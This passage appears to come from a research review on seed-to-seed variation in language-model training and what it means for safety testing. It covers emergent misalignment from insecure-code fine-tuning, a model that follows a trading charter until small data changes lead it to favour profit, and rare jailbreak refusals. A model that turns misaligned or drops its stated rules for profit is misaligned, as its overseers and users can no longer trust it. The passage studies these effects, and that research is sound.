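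In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that larger models differed more from one another than smaller ones did. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. They then used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. Models with three layers clustered around 70% correct and applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were each more consistent, but most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

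Safety training could be ambiguous in the same way, because its examples might fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests worded like these". If so, larger models might be more consistent within each run, but different runs could still learn different rules.

### Safety tests on larger models

The most direct evidence would come from repeating pretraining above 7 billion parameters and testing the safety of each resulting model. We found no such experiment, and no statement from a frontier developer about how much its own repeated runs differ. Developers may have unpublished results.

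Training runs are rarely repeated at these sizes, even for ordinary tests. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares training methods at up to 3.1 billion parameters with three seeds each, and describes independent repeats as uncommon at that scale. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports three seeds for some designs at 7 billion parameters.

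For models of up to 32 billion parameters, *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates noise from the last 30 snapshots of a single run. This uses variation over time within one run as a substitute for variation between runs, which resembles the ergodic assumption. All 30 snapshots share the effects of chance earlier in training, so they can't show how far that run is from the average across runs.

Researchers have also repeated fine-tuning on much larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, to see how often this caused emergent misalignment. They used two seeds per model and compared each result with the same model fine-tuned on secure code. An automatic judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the average score fell for the five models with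 a statistically significant drop on at least one seed.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |

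The gap between seeds doesn't shrink as models get larger, and the widest, 1.36 points, is in one of the two largest models. Some of these gaps may be measurement noise. Llama's drop of 0.99 wasn't significant, so its standard error must be at least about 0.5, and the 1.07-point gap between its two seeds could easily arise by chance. The second seed also gave the larger drop in all five models. If each seed fixed the same order of examples for every model, the five gaps aren't independent evidence.

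The effect depended strongly on model size. Only models with more than 200 billion parameters had a significant drop on both seeds. A developer that repeated this experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model would probably have seen no misalignment, so it would have had no spread to extrapolate to larger models.

Researchers often stop repeating runs at larger model sizes, where the evidence would be most useful. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, because more runs required too much compute. The standard deviation of its measured effects was often larger than their average. *DACE* repeated its safety training at 7 billion parameters but not at 14 billion.

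Large models may also differ from small ones in design. Many are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* leaves open whether this increases the variation between seeds. All three fine-tuning runs of its 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but one run failed to give an answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% for another.

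Frontier models also get far more post-training than the models in Chang and colleagues' study, which might erase differences between base models. The evidence is mixed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed social bias through every training stage of OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Overall bias appeared early in pretraining and barely changed in post-training.

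Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that post-training can have a much larger effect. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow a fictional trading charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Post-training can therefore override what a model learned earlier, but small differences in post-training can have large effects.

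Cost doesn't fully explain the lack of repeats at intermediate sizes. OpenAI's *gpt oss* reports that training its 120-billion-parameter open model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that is $3.2 million to $6.3 million. The 20-billion-parameter open model took just over a tenth as many chip-hours, so OpenAI could have trained it five times for about half the cost of one larger run. By giving those five models the same post-training, it could have measured how much safety results vary between seeds at 20 times the size that Chang and colleagues reached.

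### Average agreement and rare behaviour

Even if larger models converge in their average predictions, they could still differ in rare harmful behaviour, because rare situations have little effect on an average.

Suppose jailbreaks make up one in every 10,000 contexts. One model starts to refuse them 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the two agree exactly on everything else. If each response to a jailbreak is treated as a choice between refusing and complying, the models' divergence on a jailbreak is 4.5, but their average divergence over all contexts is only 0.00045. Two models would have the same average divergence if they gave probabilities of 50% and 51.5% to the same two-way choice in every context, a difference nobody would notice.

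Fehlauer and colleagues found that their models came to agree well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but ended training further apart on infrequent words than they had begun. Runs have few chances to converge on contexts that are rare in training, and most jailbreaks are also rare.

Overall safety scores can hide differences for the same reason. Yahia and colleagues measured how often ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models preferred a stereotyped sentence to an alternative. The overall rate varied by 3.94 points between the highest and lowest seeds, but the rate for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Much of the larger range may come from having few sentence pairs in that category. A gap of 19.44 points equals 7 in 36, which suggests that the category has only 36 or 72 pairs. With 72 independent pairs, the highest and lowest scores of ten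 equally biased models could typically differ by up to about 18 points by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspect that unreliable tests explain much of the variation in their bias scores.

Baines and colleagues' two larger models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often in ordinary conversation, but one followed it in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%. That difference came from a deliberate change to the training data. Nobody has yet tested whether chance alone can produce a similar difference between two runs of a model that large.
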